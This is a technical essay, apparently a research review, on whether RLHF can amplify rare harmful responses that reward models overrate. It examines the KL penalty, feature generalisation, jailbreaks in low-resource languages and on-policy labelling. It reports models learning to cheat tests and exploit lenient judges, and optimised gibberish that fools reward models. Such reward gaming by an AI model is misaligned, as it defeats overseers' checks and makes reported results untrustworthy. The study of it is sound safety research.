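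In simulations with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 arms, the standard fit overfitted, and policies trained on it over-optimised. With smoothing, the expected loss kept falling until it converged, and the policy reached the highest reward. A pessimistic version of the standard fit also failed, perhaps because its guarantee requires bounded rewards. The researchers used only one random seed.

They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. A 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and served as the true reward. The standard models began to overfit after one or two passes over the data, and the true reward of policies trained on them started to fall within a few thousand steps. With smoothing, the true reward kept rising. These results concern average quality, so they don't show what happened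 to any rare class of answers.

Smoothing erases correct labels as well as wrong ones, which is a drawback for rare harmful responses. If the gas instructions appear once and lose, smoothing returns their score to roughly where it started. Smoothing still removes the extreme lead in the bandit example. With the KL penalty, a response that scores no higher than typical answers then stays about as rare as it was under the reference policy.

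### Responses that nobody compared

If a reward model stores a separate score for each response, a response that nobody compared simply keeps its initial score. In the bandit example, a fourth arm with no comparisons would finish with a net count of zero, above arm 2 and below arm 1. This is arbitrary but not especially dangerous while a KL penalty applies. (DPO is less safe here. In a simulation by Song and colleagues with 500 responses and comparisons among only half of them, DPO raised the average probability of the other half, although nothing in the data suggested that they were any good.)

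Neural networks don't store separate scores. They compute a score from features that many responses share, so comparisons between some responses also change the scores of others. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses and two features:

| Response | Features | In the data? | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 0) | yes | 1 |
| y₂ | (½, ½) | yes | 5.5 |
| y₃ | (0, 1) | no | 10 |

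The reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights 1 and 10. (The paper prints the weights in the opposite order, but its conclusion requires this one.) Because y₂ lies halfway between y₁ and y₃, any reward model of this form must satisfy

r̂(y₃) = 2 · r̂(y₂) − r̂(y₁)

The reward model learns from comparisons between y₁ and y₂ that y₂ is better by 4.5, so it scores y₃ 4.5 higher than y₂. Training then raises the probability of y₃, the best response, even though no labeller saw it.

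If the weights are reversed, a harmful response that was never compared gets a low score for the same reason. Suppose y₁ is a refusal, y₂ gives vague hints about making the gas, and y₃ gives full instructions. When labellers prefer the refusal to the hints, the reward model also learns to score the full instructions lowest. The data don't need to cover every response as long as they cover the features that determine the reward.

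Song and colleagues simulated preference training with 100 responses and 16 features. None of their 10,000 comparisons, all among the first 50 responses, included the best response. Both reinforcement learning and DPO still increased the probability of the best response, while reducing the probability of the preferred responses in the data.

### When shared features mislead

The same mechanism can fail when the network's features don't match the reasons for the judges' preferences. Suppose a reward model has one feature for dangerous wording and another for step-by-step detail. On ordinary prompts, judges prefer detailed answers by 2 points. On dangerous prompts, they prefer a refusal to detailed instructions in plain English by 3 points. To fit both preferences, the reward model must give detail a weight of 2 and dangerous wording a weight of −5.

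Now suppose the reference policy occasionally gives the same instructions in a style so rare that the network fails to recognise the dangerous wording.

| Response to a dangerous prompt | Dangerous wording | Detailed steps | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions in plain English | 1 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Instructions in the rare style | 0 | 1 | −3 | 2 |

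All the labels are correct, the reward model fits every comparison exactly, and more data of the same kind would not change it. Yet it scores the instructions in the rare style 5 points too high and 2 points above a refusal. With q = 10^-6 and λ = 0.1, the trained policy gives these instructions 99.8% of the time.

This failure requires the reward model to detect a rare harmful response's attractive qualities much better than its harm. If the model detects a fraction s of the usual danger signal, the learned reward is 2 − 5s. At λ = 0.1, the instructions need a lead of about 1.4 to reach even odds, so s must be below 0.12. If s is above 0.4, the refusal scores higher and the instructions become even rarer. The strange style must also leave the credit for detail intact. If it weakens the detail and danger signals equally, the reward is 2s − 5s, which is never positive.

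Reward models can give too much credit to a superficial quality. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to score apologies highly, after which the policy apologised persistently and training collapsed. Apologies are hardly harmful, but the case shows that a learned preference for one feature can override everything else in a response.

### Light and heavy tails

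Kwa and colleagues looked at reward errors statistically, and proved that a KL penalty cannot contain them if they are heavy-tailed. Their proof constructs a policy that gives responses scoring above a threshold t with probability c/t, where c is the desired gain, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. These responses add at least about c to the average learned reward. If the reference policy gives them with probability F(t), the KL divergence is roughly

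(c/t) · log( (c/t) / F(t) )

Suppose c = 1 and t = 1,000, so that the policy gives the extreme responses once in a thousand answers. The cost depends on the tail:

| Tail of the learned reward | F(t) | Approximate KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy (power law) | t^-3 | 0.013 |
| Exponential | e^-t | 0.99 |
| Normal | about e^(−t²/2) | 500 |

The power law has a heavy tail, so extreme scores are common enough that raising t further brings the KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as one likes. With an exponential tail the divergence stays near 1, and with a normal tail it keeps growing.

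Light-tailed errors are harmless under a weak penalty if they are independent of the true reward. When the learned reward is the true reward plus an error, the factor exp(r̂/λ) in the formula for π_opt splits into exp(true reward/λ) and exp(error/λ). If the error is independent of the true reward and, say, normally distributed, the second factor doesn't affect how the policy weighs true reward, so the policy gets exactly as much true reward as it would with a perfect reward model. The policy also drifts towards responses with large errors, which adds some KL divergence without changing the true reward.

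To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter responses from Llama 7B-chat. They then compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions, and used the Hill estimator, a standard measure of how quickly a tail decays. The Pythia scores on random text and the Starling scores on Llama's responses both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that might suggest a heavy tail. They also tested deliberately optimised strings. Giving the best one in 1% of answers would raise the average score by less than 0.03 and increase the KL divergence from the reference policy by more than 13 nats.

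This is good evidence against heavy tails in those two models, but we can learn little from it about rare harmful responses. A class of response that Llama gives once in a million answers has only a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16,000 samples. It could have a lead of 2 without appearing in any of the plots, and a lead of that size doesn't make a tail heavy.

Independence is the less plausible assumption. In the example with the rare style, the error is large because the response is harmful and the reward model missed the harm. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence seems to fail in practice. Other researchers have seen true reward fall under heavy optimisation, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent, and Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the likely explanation. It isn't enough for errors to average zero at every level of true reward either. They give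 an example in which only responses of middling quality have errors. The highest scores then come almost entirely from those responses, so further optimisation cannot raise true reward above the middle range.

### How reward models treat unfamiliar text

The evidence suggests that reward models don't generally overrate unfamiliar responses. If they did, rare responses would be dangerous by default. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the reward-model benchmark RewardBench 2. Random strings of tokens scored −3.4 on average, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers, and none outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. A related reward model built on Qwen gave similar results.

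But when the researchers searched for gibberish that would score well, they found strings averaging 43.8 on the Llama-based model, and all 800 of the strings they evaluated beat GPT-5. That average is about 26 points above a good answer, which itself scores 21 points above random noise. The argument from bounded rewards depends on the headroom H being modest, but for this reward model, without clipping, H is larger than the gap between random noise and a good answer.

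The search had no KL penalty, which would probably have ruled these strings out. The optimised strings of Kwa and colleagues had a KL divergence of about 10 nats per token. At that rate, a string of 2,048 tokens would have a divergence of around 20,000 nats, but a score lead of 26 offsets only 260 nats at λ = 0.1. Repetitive text is easier to predict, so the real divergence may be much lower, but it would have to be nearly 80 times lower for the lead to offset it. The experiment shows that some strings get very high scores, but it doesn't show that any fluent harmful answers do.

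*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten leading open reward models to score every possible one-token answer, rather than a sample, to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models' vocabularies contain up to 256,000 tokens. One model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", "wonder", "hope" and "joy", and some of its lowest to words for killers and massacres. It generalised sensibly here, since labellers can hardly have compared most of these answers. But it also scored "pathologist" near the bottom, and the paper found that reward models systematically marked down references to some identity groups, possibly as a side effect of harmlessness training.

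Similarly trained reward models often ranked the tokens differently, as we would expect if preference data leave many scores undetermined and those scores depend on the base model and the details of training. The models also overvalued common tokens. If that bias extends to longer responses, it favors common responses over rare ones and makes the dangerous error less likely.

Moderately unusual text may be a bigger problem than gibberish. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus et al., 2023) replaced or deleted random words in summaries and their prompts. As the summaries became slightly stranger, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence. Once they became very strange, its confidence fell too. The worst-case argument depends on overconfident scores for nearly normal responses, which also incur only a small KL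 penalty.

Reward models can become less accurate when a text's format changes, even if its meaning stays the same. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) changed the prompts and answers in an existing benchmark in 28 ways, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra punctuation. On safety questions, an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 75.3%. Training the model to give paraphrases similar scores reduced the fall to 5.8 points. However, that model was less accurate to begin with, and its accuracy on the altered safety questions was 73.1%, slightly below the ordinary model's.

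Most of these changes affected both answers in a pair equally, so they test whether the reward model still ranks two oddly formatted answers correctly. The policy, however, chooses between an oddly formatted harmful answer and an ordinary refusal. A more direct test would put only the harmful answer in the unusual format and measure how often it outscores the refusal and by how much, since accuracy alone doesn't show the margin.

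### Unseen responses and unseen prompts

The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls generalisation to unseen prompts, responses and policies the central obstacle in reward modelling. These three kinds of generalisation need to be treated separately here, because the argument about reference-policy sampling concerns responses that the reference policy rarely produces, whatever the prompt.

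LeVine and colleagues studied a reward model that scored summaries. To separate the effects of prompts and responses, they translated the prompts, the responses or both from English into French, Spanish and German.

| Prompt | Response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Unfamiliar responses did more than three times as much damage as unfamiliar prompts. This agrees with the concern about rare responses, though the model was small by current standards and the task did not involve harm. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) likewise found accuracies of about 60% on pairs that included poorly supported responses, against 72–76% on other pairs. DPO's implicit rewards may generalise even worse. The survey *Enhancing Large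 Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that they can lose up to 7% more accuracy than explicit reward models on responses from a different policy.

A harmful response can be missing from the preference data because its prompt is rare or because the reference policy rarely gives that response to the prompt. The KL penalty depends on how often the reference policy gives the response once it has the prompt, not on how rare the prompt is, so it may do little to discourage a harmful response that is missing only because its prompt is rare.

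Suppose one prompt in a million is a dangerous request in Swahili, and the reference policy complies with 30% of them (q = 0.3). A dataset of 100,000 pairs has only a 10% chance of containing such a prompt, so labellers will probably never see the harmful answers. If the reward model scores compliance and refusal equally, the optimal policy for that reward model still complies 30% of the time. To bring compliance down to 1% at λ = 0.1, the reward model must score refusals at least 0.37 higher. A reward model can therefore leave a policy dangerous on unseen prompts just by scoring harmful answers the same as refusals, whereas with unseen responses it has to score the harmful answer much higher.

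Another, simpler possibility is that the reward model is right but the policy never trained on the prompt. The formula for π_opt applies only to prompts on which training has optimised the policy. On other prompts, the policy's behaviour depends on how well its learned refusals generalise.

### Are jailbreaks this failure?

Fluri and colleagues suggest that their theorem may explain why jailbreaks are common and hard to remove. The clearest published evidence concerns harmful requests in languages with little training data. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three chat models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in widely used languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones, and they rarely refused harmless requests in either.

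This fits the account of unseen prompts better than Fluri and colleagues' argument about rare answer styles, because a Swahili answer isn't rare when the user writes in Swahili. The reference policy may well have complied often before RLHF began, in which case training failed to remove a common answer rather than making a rare one common.

Aziz and colleagues also found a direction in the models' internal activations that separates harmful from harmless requests in widely used languages. The same direction still separated them in low-resource languages, but the harmfulness scores were all lower, so harmful requests less often reached the level at which the models refuse. In the example with dangerous wording, this corresponds to an s below 1 but well above 0. Just 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language were enough to recalibrate a classifier based on these activations,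 so the models apparently had most of the information they needed to refuse but didn't use it.

By contrast, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that prompts in these languages connect only weakly to the internal representations that models use for safety in English, although its evidence is correlational. The two findings are compatible if the signal is present but weak. Both studies examined chat models, and a reward model built on the same base model might generalise differently.

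*MPO* (2025) comes closer to measuring rewards. It translated pairs of safe and unsafe answers into six languages and used three chat models to compute the reward gap within each pair. The gap was much smaller in Bengali and Swahili than in English and Chinese. A smaller gap is enough to explain why training on unfamiliar prompts removes less harm, but the theorem's failure requires the gap to reverse by enough to outweigh the KL penalty.

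A prompt's cultural context can make it unfamiliar, as its language can. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested leading open models on dangerous requests adapted to local cultures and found failures that translations of English requests had missed. These failures again suggest gaps in the prompts used to collect preference data. Developers could fill those gaps without changing how they sample responses.

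So jailbreaks are weak evidence that reference-policy sampling is unsafe. They show that safety training generalises imperfectly, but most of them would be possible even if the reward model scored every response to every training prompt correctly. To distinguish the explanations, a developer would need to examine the reference policy, the reward model and the trained policy on the same failing prompts:

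| Measurement on the failing prompts | If the reward model overrates a rare response | If the policy did not train on such prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers from the reference policy | Very rare | Possibly common |
| Harmful answers after RLHF | Much more common than before | About as common as before, or somewhat rarer |
| Reward model's preference | Harmful answer, by a wide margin | Refusal |
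| Further training on these prompts with the same reward model | Makes the failure worse | Reduces the failure |

If the reward model is nearly indifferent on these prompts, it is generalising poorly to unseen prompts, and further training will change little. The developer could confirm this by translating or reformatting only the prompt, only the responses, or both, as LeVine and colleagues did with summaries, and recording the reward gap each time. The test in the last row of the table is the most informative because it holds the reward model fixed and changes only the prompts the policy trains on.

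## Whether policy optimisation reaches the misjudged responses

A reward model that overrates a rare response does no damage unless training makes the policy give that response more often. The theorem of Fluri and colleagues assumes this step by taking the policy to be the exact optimum. Reaching that optimum would mean reweighting every possible response at once, including responses that no model has ever produced. Real training can't do this, because it works by repeatedly sampling some responses, scoring them, and adjusting the policy slightly.

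### What training on samples reinforces

Most RLHF uses policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of sampled responses that score above average and lower the probability of those that score below it. Each update is an average, over the sampled responses, of

A(y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of parameter change that raises the probability of y fastest. The advantage A(y) is the response's learned reward minus its penalty, measured relative to the average of that difference for the prompt. An unsampled response contributes nothing to the update, however high its advantage would have been.

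Lowering the probability of other responses doesn't raise a rare misjudged response's probability much in absolute terms either. If training eliminates a response that had 90% of the probability and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest the same, each remaining response becomes ten times as likely. A response with a probability of one in a million rises only to one in 100,000.

The two-answer example shows how slow direct reinforcement can be. Suppose the policy has one adjustable parameter for each answer, the reward model gives the bad answer a lead of Δ, and there is no penalty. With exact gradients, the bad answer's probability p grows at the rate

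dp/dt = 2Δ · p²(1 − p)²

One factor of p appears because the samples rarely contain the bad answer, and the other because a small change in a parameter barely changes a tiny probability. With Δ = 1.6, the bad answer takes 34 units of training time to go from one in a hundred to one half, but about 312,000 units to get there from one in a million. In the exact formula, by contrast, an answer that is ten times rarer needs a lead only 0.23 larger at λ = 0.1. The KL penalty adds little protection at the start, because it is zero while the policy matches the reference and only 0.23 for the bad answer once that answer is ten times as common.

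*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar equation for GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and divides their advantages by the spread of rewards in the group. This division magnifies a high reward that few responses receive. Under the equation, if the reward always favours the bad answer, that answer's probability reaches one half in time proportional to 1/√q instead of 1/q. But this result assumes very large groups. In a group of eight with rewards of 0 or 1, the largest possible advantage is about 2.5, so the boost from the division stops growing once the bad answer is much rarer than one in eight.

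### More training samples than labels

The protection from rarity depends on how many responses training draws. The table compares 100,000 labelled pairs with a training run of ten million samples, assuming the response's probability stays at q.

| Reference probability q | Expected appearances in the labelled pairs | Expected appearances in training | Chance that only training samples it |
|---|---|---|---|
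| 10^-5 | 2 | 100 | 14% |
| 10^-6 | 0.2 | 10 | 82% |
| 10^-7 | 0.02 | 1 | 62% |
| 10^-8 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 9.5% |

For a one-in-a-million response, the most likely outcome is that no labeller sees it and training samples it about ten times, which is also the worst outcome. Only large runs draw enough samples for this to happen. Many published experiments draw fewer responses than a large preference dataset contains, so they would probably never sample such a response.

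A policy also usually fails to learn a misjudged response that it samples only a few times. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with another language model's verdicts as the only reward and no KL penalty. Some of these judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". All 14 known kinds of such answers together made up only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy. In a control run against a vulnerable judge, they appeared only 5 times in 76,800 samples, and the policy did not learn to exploit them.

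The researchers then added the worthless answers to the policy's fine-tuning data to make them more common. The policy went on to exploit these answers in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the answer with the highest *exposure*, which is how often the policy gives an answer multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. The judge's error rate alone predicted the first exploited answer in only 6 of the 12. A judge's worst flaw may therefore do no harm if the policy rarely gives the answers that trigger it.

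The policy was rewarded between 234 and 804 times for each exploited answer before it was clearly exploiting that answer. If an answer kept appearing once per million samples, 300 rewards would take 300 million samples, thirty times the run in the table. Reinforcement speeds this up, but in these experiments the policy was rewarded for the first answers it came to exploit at only 1.2 to 3.4 times the initial rate. This extrapolates far from one small model, but it suggests that ten appearances would rarely be enough on their own for the policy to start exploiting an answer.

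Two other findings make the protection less dependable. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a wrongly accepted answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward and so received about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on easy problems. Starting probabilities also predicted only which flaw the policy would find first, not which it would exploit at the end of training. In three of four runs with a particular mix of planted answers, an answer that the judge accepted more often had by then replaced the one that took hold first.

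The starting probability can also change before reinforcement learning begins. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles that they could either solve or pass by tampering with the tests. Only two of eight models learned to tamper through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 worked solutions, of which 1.2% cheated. These models still cheated at a rate near zero when reinforcement learning started, but several began exploiting the tests within 100 steps, though Llama 3.1 8B never did, and two peaked at 80–90%. An observed rate near zero is therefore weak evidence of safety, because a small test can't distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a billion, and reinforcement learning is much more likely to amplify the first.

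### Reinforcement that spreads to unsampled responses

Responses share features in a policy network, as they do in a reward model, so an update that favours one response also changes the probabilities of others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse this in a simplified policy that gives each response y a list of features φ(y). Training adjusts the weights on these features to set the response's *logit*, the number that the softmax function turns into a probability. Without a penalty, the logit of y changes at the rate

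π(y) · A(y) · ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ_(z≠y) π(z) · A(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

The first term is direct reinforcement, which is tiny for a rare response. The second is the effect of every other response, weighted by how much its features overlap with those of y. This term can be large even if y never appears in the samples.

Suppose the chatbot gives brief safety advice half the time and detailed safety advice the other half, and the reward model prefers detail. The two kinds of advice have feature lists of length 1 that don't overlap. The gas instructions, with q = 10^-6, never appear in the samples and share no features with brief advice. By the time detailed advice makes up 99.75% of the answers, the probability of the instructions depends on their overlap with detailed advice:

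| Overlap with detailed advice | Change in the probability of the gas instructions |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls by more than half |
| 1 | doubles |
| 2 | becomes 40 times as high |

So the instructions become much more likely only if they have more of the rewarded quality than the advice that training sampled, for instance because they are even more detailed. Similarity to a rewarded response isn't enough. After a 40-fold rise the instructions would still be rare, but they would appear about 400 times in ten million further samples, and reinforcing them directly could then make them common.

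Experiments confirm that training affects responses it never sampled. Khalifa and colleagues report that models that learned to cheat in Countdown-Code also cheated on ordinary programming benchmarks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) replicates an earlier finding that reinforcement learning on tasks where models can cheat makes them misbehave in unrelated tests. However, these studies measured behaviour on new prompts, where the bad responses may not have been very rare before training.

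There is also evidence that training makes rare responses rarer. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) shows that when groups are small, updates can miss rare correct answers and shift their probability to common ones, even as the model's overall accuracy rises. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems with several correct solutions, and the variety of its correct solutions fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. But in both studies, rare correct answers earned the same reward as common ones. An overrated response earns more, so a few samples of it can reverse the decline.

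### Which reward errors do harm

Shang and colleagues use the same simplified policy to classify reward errors by their effect on training. They assume a single prompt, exact gradients, very small steps and no KL penalty. An error is usually harmless if the misjudged response scores below the policy's average when training starts, because the policy has no reason to move towards it. (The exception is a response that was actually the best one.) An error is also harmless if the response is improbable enough. Let q be the total initial probability of all the misjudged responses. Training on the faulty reward and training on the true one then give policies within a total-variation distance ε of each other up to time T, provided that

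q ≤ 2ε / (E · exp(10B²T))

where E is the largest error and B is the length of the longest feature list.

Because of the exponential, this guarantee expires before the policy has learned much. With q = 10^-6, ε = 0.01, B = 1 and E = 2 (the largest error the reward scale allows), it lasts until T = 0.92. In the same model, a policy choosing between two unrelated answers whose rewards differ by 1 needs 2.4 units of time to go from 50% to 75% on the better one. The guarantee is also very conservative, since a rare response that shares no features with the others would need hundreds of thousands of units to become dominant. Where a real network falls between these extremes depends on how much its features overlap.

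This result is compatible with the theorem of Fluri and colleagues. A rare enough error is harmless for a given amount of training, but training for long enough can make an error of any given rarity harmful. The theorem in effect assumes that training has gone on that long.

Scoring a mediocre response too low can even speed up progress towards the best one. If the mediocre response is much more common, training otherwise concentrates on it first and can stall there for an arbitrarily long time. Shang and colleagues treat this stall as an obstacle to good responses, but it protects users when the highest score belongs to an overrated harmful response, because the policy's probability shifts to ordinary good answers first. The protection may be temporary. In a small example in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), longer training could reach unlikely responses after the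 likely ones had converged.

To test their classification, Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models each, and used a separate reward model in place of the true reward. They compared ordinary accuracy with a "harm-aware" version, which does not penalise a wrong ranking of two responses if the worse one still scores below the policy's average. The harm-aware version was usually better at predicting which reward models would produce good policies, but its correlation with the outcome stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

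Giving less weight to errors on improbable responses did not consistently improve the predictions. This is only a weak test of the claim that such errors are harmless, because the weights used the average probability per token. A 200-token response with a probability of 10^-60 was therefore weighted as if its probability were one half. The experiments give better support for the harmlessness of the first kind of error than of the second, which is the kind relevant to reference-policy sampling.

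### Responses outside the reward model's data

So far, q has been the response's probability at the start of training. The policy's distribution changes during training, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* measured whether it moves away from the reward model's data. The researchers trained a model to predict each next token in the preference dataset. A response counts as *supported* if this model gives every token in it a probability above zero, or in practice at least one in 10,000.

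They then trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, against small reward models, using a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The share of unsupported responses rose during training. They measured the reward model's accuracy by pairing each response with the initial model's answer to the same prompt and checking whether the reward model and the gold model scored the same one higher.

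| Training run | Agreement on supported responses | Agreement on unsupported responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 59.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so in two of the three runs the reward model had lost more than half of its advantage over chance on unsupported responses. Some of this gap may arise because unsupported responses were more common late in training, when the policy had already learned to favour responses that the reward model overrates. But an intervention suggests that lack of support also matters. When the researchers gave unsupported tokens the lowest possible value during training, these tokens stayed rare and the gold reward kept rising. Under standard training without a KL penalty, unsupported tokens became more common as the gold reward fell.

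This is direct evidence that optimisation leads policies to responses that the reward model misjudges. But those responses aren't necessarily rare in the theorem's sense. If one token in a thousand falls below the threshold, 18% of 200-token responses contain at least one such token. A single unlikely word makes a harmless answer unsupported, while gas instructions written only in predictable words could count as supported even if the dataset contains nothing like them.

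### Over-optimisation and what averages miss

The broader evidence comes from reward over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton first measured it systematically in 2022, using a gold reward model as the standard of quality. In Aouad and colleagues' summary of the result, the gold reward at first grows like the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, then declines. The pattern also appears without a gold model. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) split a preference dataset in half and trained one reward model on each half. Training a policy against the first reward model also raised its score on the second, but only until about 150,000 training samples.

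Recent measurements support this. One experiment in the study of supported responses used GPT-4o to compare each trained policy's answers with the initial model's. The policy from standard training won 50.8% of comparisons after 79 steps but 46.8% after 158, although its learned reward kept rising. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a sharper divergence in a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The model's training reward rose while an independent evaluator's scores fell, and the rate of reward hacking reached 42.6%.

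These results show that training regularly finds errors in a reward model, sometimes within a few hundred steps. But they measure only average quality. Bagnell, Schneider and Zanette (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, point out that two policies with the same mean reward can differ greatly in how often they produce a rare, excellent response. The same is true of rare, terrible ones. If the gas instructions went from one answer in a million to one in a thousand, the average true reward would fall by at most 0.1% of its range. A change that small would be lost in the noise of a win rate measured on 512 prompts, which has a standard error of about two percentage points.

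The experiments by Aouad and colleagues are also poorly suited to detecting harm from rare misjudged responses. For each of 128 test prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from the reference policy and reweighted them with the formula for π_opt, without training a policy. In about a million responses, a kind of response with q = 10^-6 would be expected to appear about once. Even if the reweighting gave that response most of the probability on its prompt, the other 127 prompts would dilute the effect. A gold model might not detect the harm anyway, since it is also a reward model and may misjudge the same rare responses.

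If harmful answers replaced all others on ordinary prompts, developers would see it in the averages before release. If this happened only on the one prompt in a thousand that concerns household chemicals, average quality would fall by just 0.1% of the range, the same drop as from a thousandfold rise in harmful answers across all prompts.

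## Collecting comparisons from the policy being trained

Many researchers would keep collecting data instead of changing the penalty. With on-policy sampling, the developer draws new pairs of responses from the policy being trained, asks judges to label them, refits the reward model and trains the policy again. If training has made a response that the reward model overrates common, it will appear often in the new pairs. Judges can then reject it, which provides the data needed to correct the reward model's error.

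### A second round in the two-answer example

With q = 10^-6 and λ = 0.1, the faulty reward model in the two-answer example produced a policy that gives the bad answer 90% of the time. Of the pairs drawn from this policy, 81% contain two bad answers, 1% contain two good ones, and 18% contain one of each. Only two in a million pairs drawn from the reference policy contain one of each.

Among 100 new pairs, judges should choose the good answer in about 13 of the 18 mixed comparisons, but the reward model predicts that they will do so in three. The average loss is now 0.14 above the best possible value, about 90,000 times the excess on the original data.

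A thousand new pairs include about 180 mixed ones, enough to estimate the reward gap with a standard error of 0.17. If the new reward model correctly scores the good answer 1 higher, and the KL penalty is still measured against the original reference policy, retraining lowers the probability of the bad answer to about 5 in 100 billion. If the developer has made the first-round policy the new reference, the probability falls only to 0.04%, about 400 times its original value.

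Labellers can also catch the error long before the bad answer dominates the policy's responses. A lead of 0.5 raises the bad answer's frequency to one in 6,700 responses, so it appears about 30 times in 100,000 pairs sampled from that policy.

Correction becomes harder, however, once the policy almost always gives the bad answer. If it does so 99.8% of the time, only 0.4% of pairs are mixed, with one good answer and one bad. A comparison between two bad answers can show which is worse, but not that both are bad. The developer can avoid this problem by drawing one answer from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, which makes nearly every pair mixed.

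Tang, Chen and He (2026) state the argument in general form in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. They use essentially the same inequality that Huang and colleagues use to justify the χ² penalty, in which √C_π limits how much the reward model's error can grow. They define the density ratios in C_π relative to the source of the labelled data, which need not be the reference policy. In the two-answer example, √C_π is 900 if all the data come from the reference policy.

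If a share s of the data comes from the new policy itself, no density ratio can exceed 1/s, so √C_π is at most 1/√s. That limit is about 1.4 if half the data come from the new policy and 10 if only 1% do. Even a small share of these new pairs removes most of the amplification. The new pairs don't make the reward model more accurate until the developer refits it, and refitting produces another policy with its own density ratios. Tang and colleagues conclude that collecting data closer to the policy's distribution can reduce the mismatch, but they don't work out how many labels a developer should buy.

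### How coverage improves from round to round

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that this process can converge quickly. They study DPO in rounds, with a new batch of pairs from the current policy each time and the original reference policy throughout. Their policies have the form

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(θ · φ(x, y))

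where φ is a list of features with length at most 1 and θ is a list of weights with length at most R. The target is the policy that the KL-penalised objective would produce from the true reward. Let θ* be its weights, and let C(r) be the worst coverage of the target by any policy whose weights are within distance r of θ*. Coverage here compares how much the features vary under the two policies, and a larger C means worse coverage.

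If the current policy is within distance r of the target, training on a batch of n pairs produces a policy whose squared distance from the target is at most proportional to C(r)/n, up to a logarithmic factor. Policies closer to the target cover it better, so C(r) falls as r does, and the next batch is more informative. If n exceeds a threshold proportional to C(R), the distance shrinks by a constant factor each round until the noise in a single batch prevents further progress.

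A learner that samples only from the reference policy doesn't get this improvement. To come within ε of θ*, it needs on the order of C(R)/ε² pairs in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs on the order of R²/ε² or C(R) · log(R/ε), whichever is larger. With R = 5, C(R) = 22,000 and ε = 0.1, these come to 2.2 million and 86,000 pairs, leaving out constants. But one constant in the on-policy bound is about 380 at λ = 0.1, enough to cancel the advantage. The result is therefore more informative about how the number of pairs grows as the required accuracy increases than about how large any particular dataset must be.

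Both approaches need a first batch from the reference policy, with a size on the order of C(R). If true rewards span a range of 1, R must be at least 1/(2λ). At that value, the general bound C(R) ≤ e^(2R) becomes e^(1/λ), which is about 22,000 at λ = 0.1 and 485 million at λ = 0.05. The same exponential limits how far a rare response can rise when rewards are bounded. Kim and colleagues point out that actual coverage may be much better than the bound.

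For rare harmful responses, a more important assumption is that every feature varies somewhat under the target policy. The required batch size is inversely proportional to the smallest variance. In the two-answer example, a feature that marks only the bad answer has a variance of about 5 × 10^-11 under the target, because the target almost never gives that answer. The guarantee would then require more than 20 billion pairs per round.

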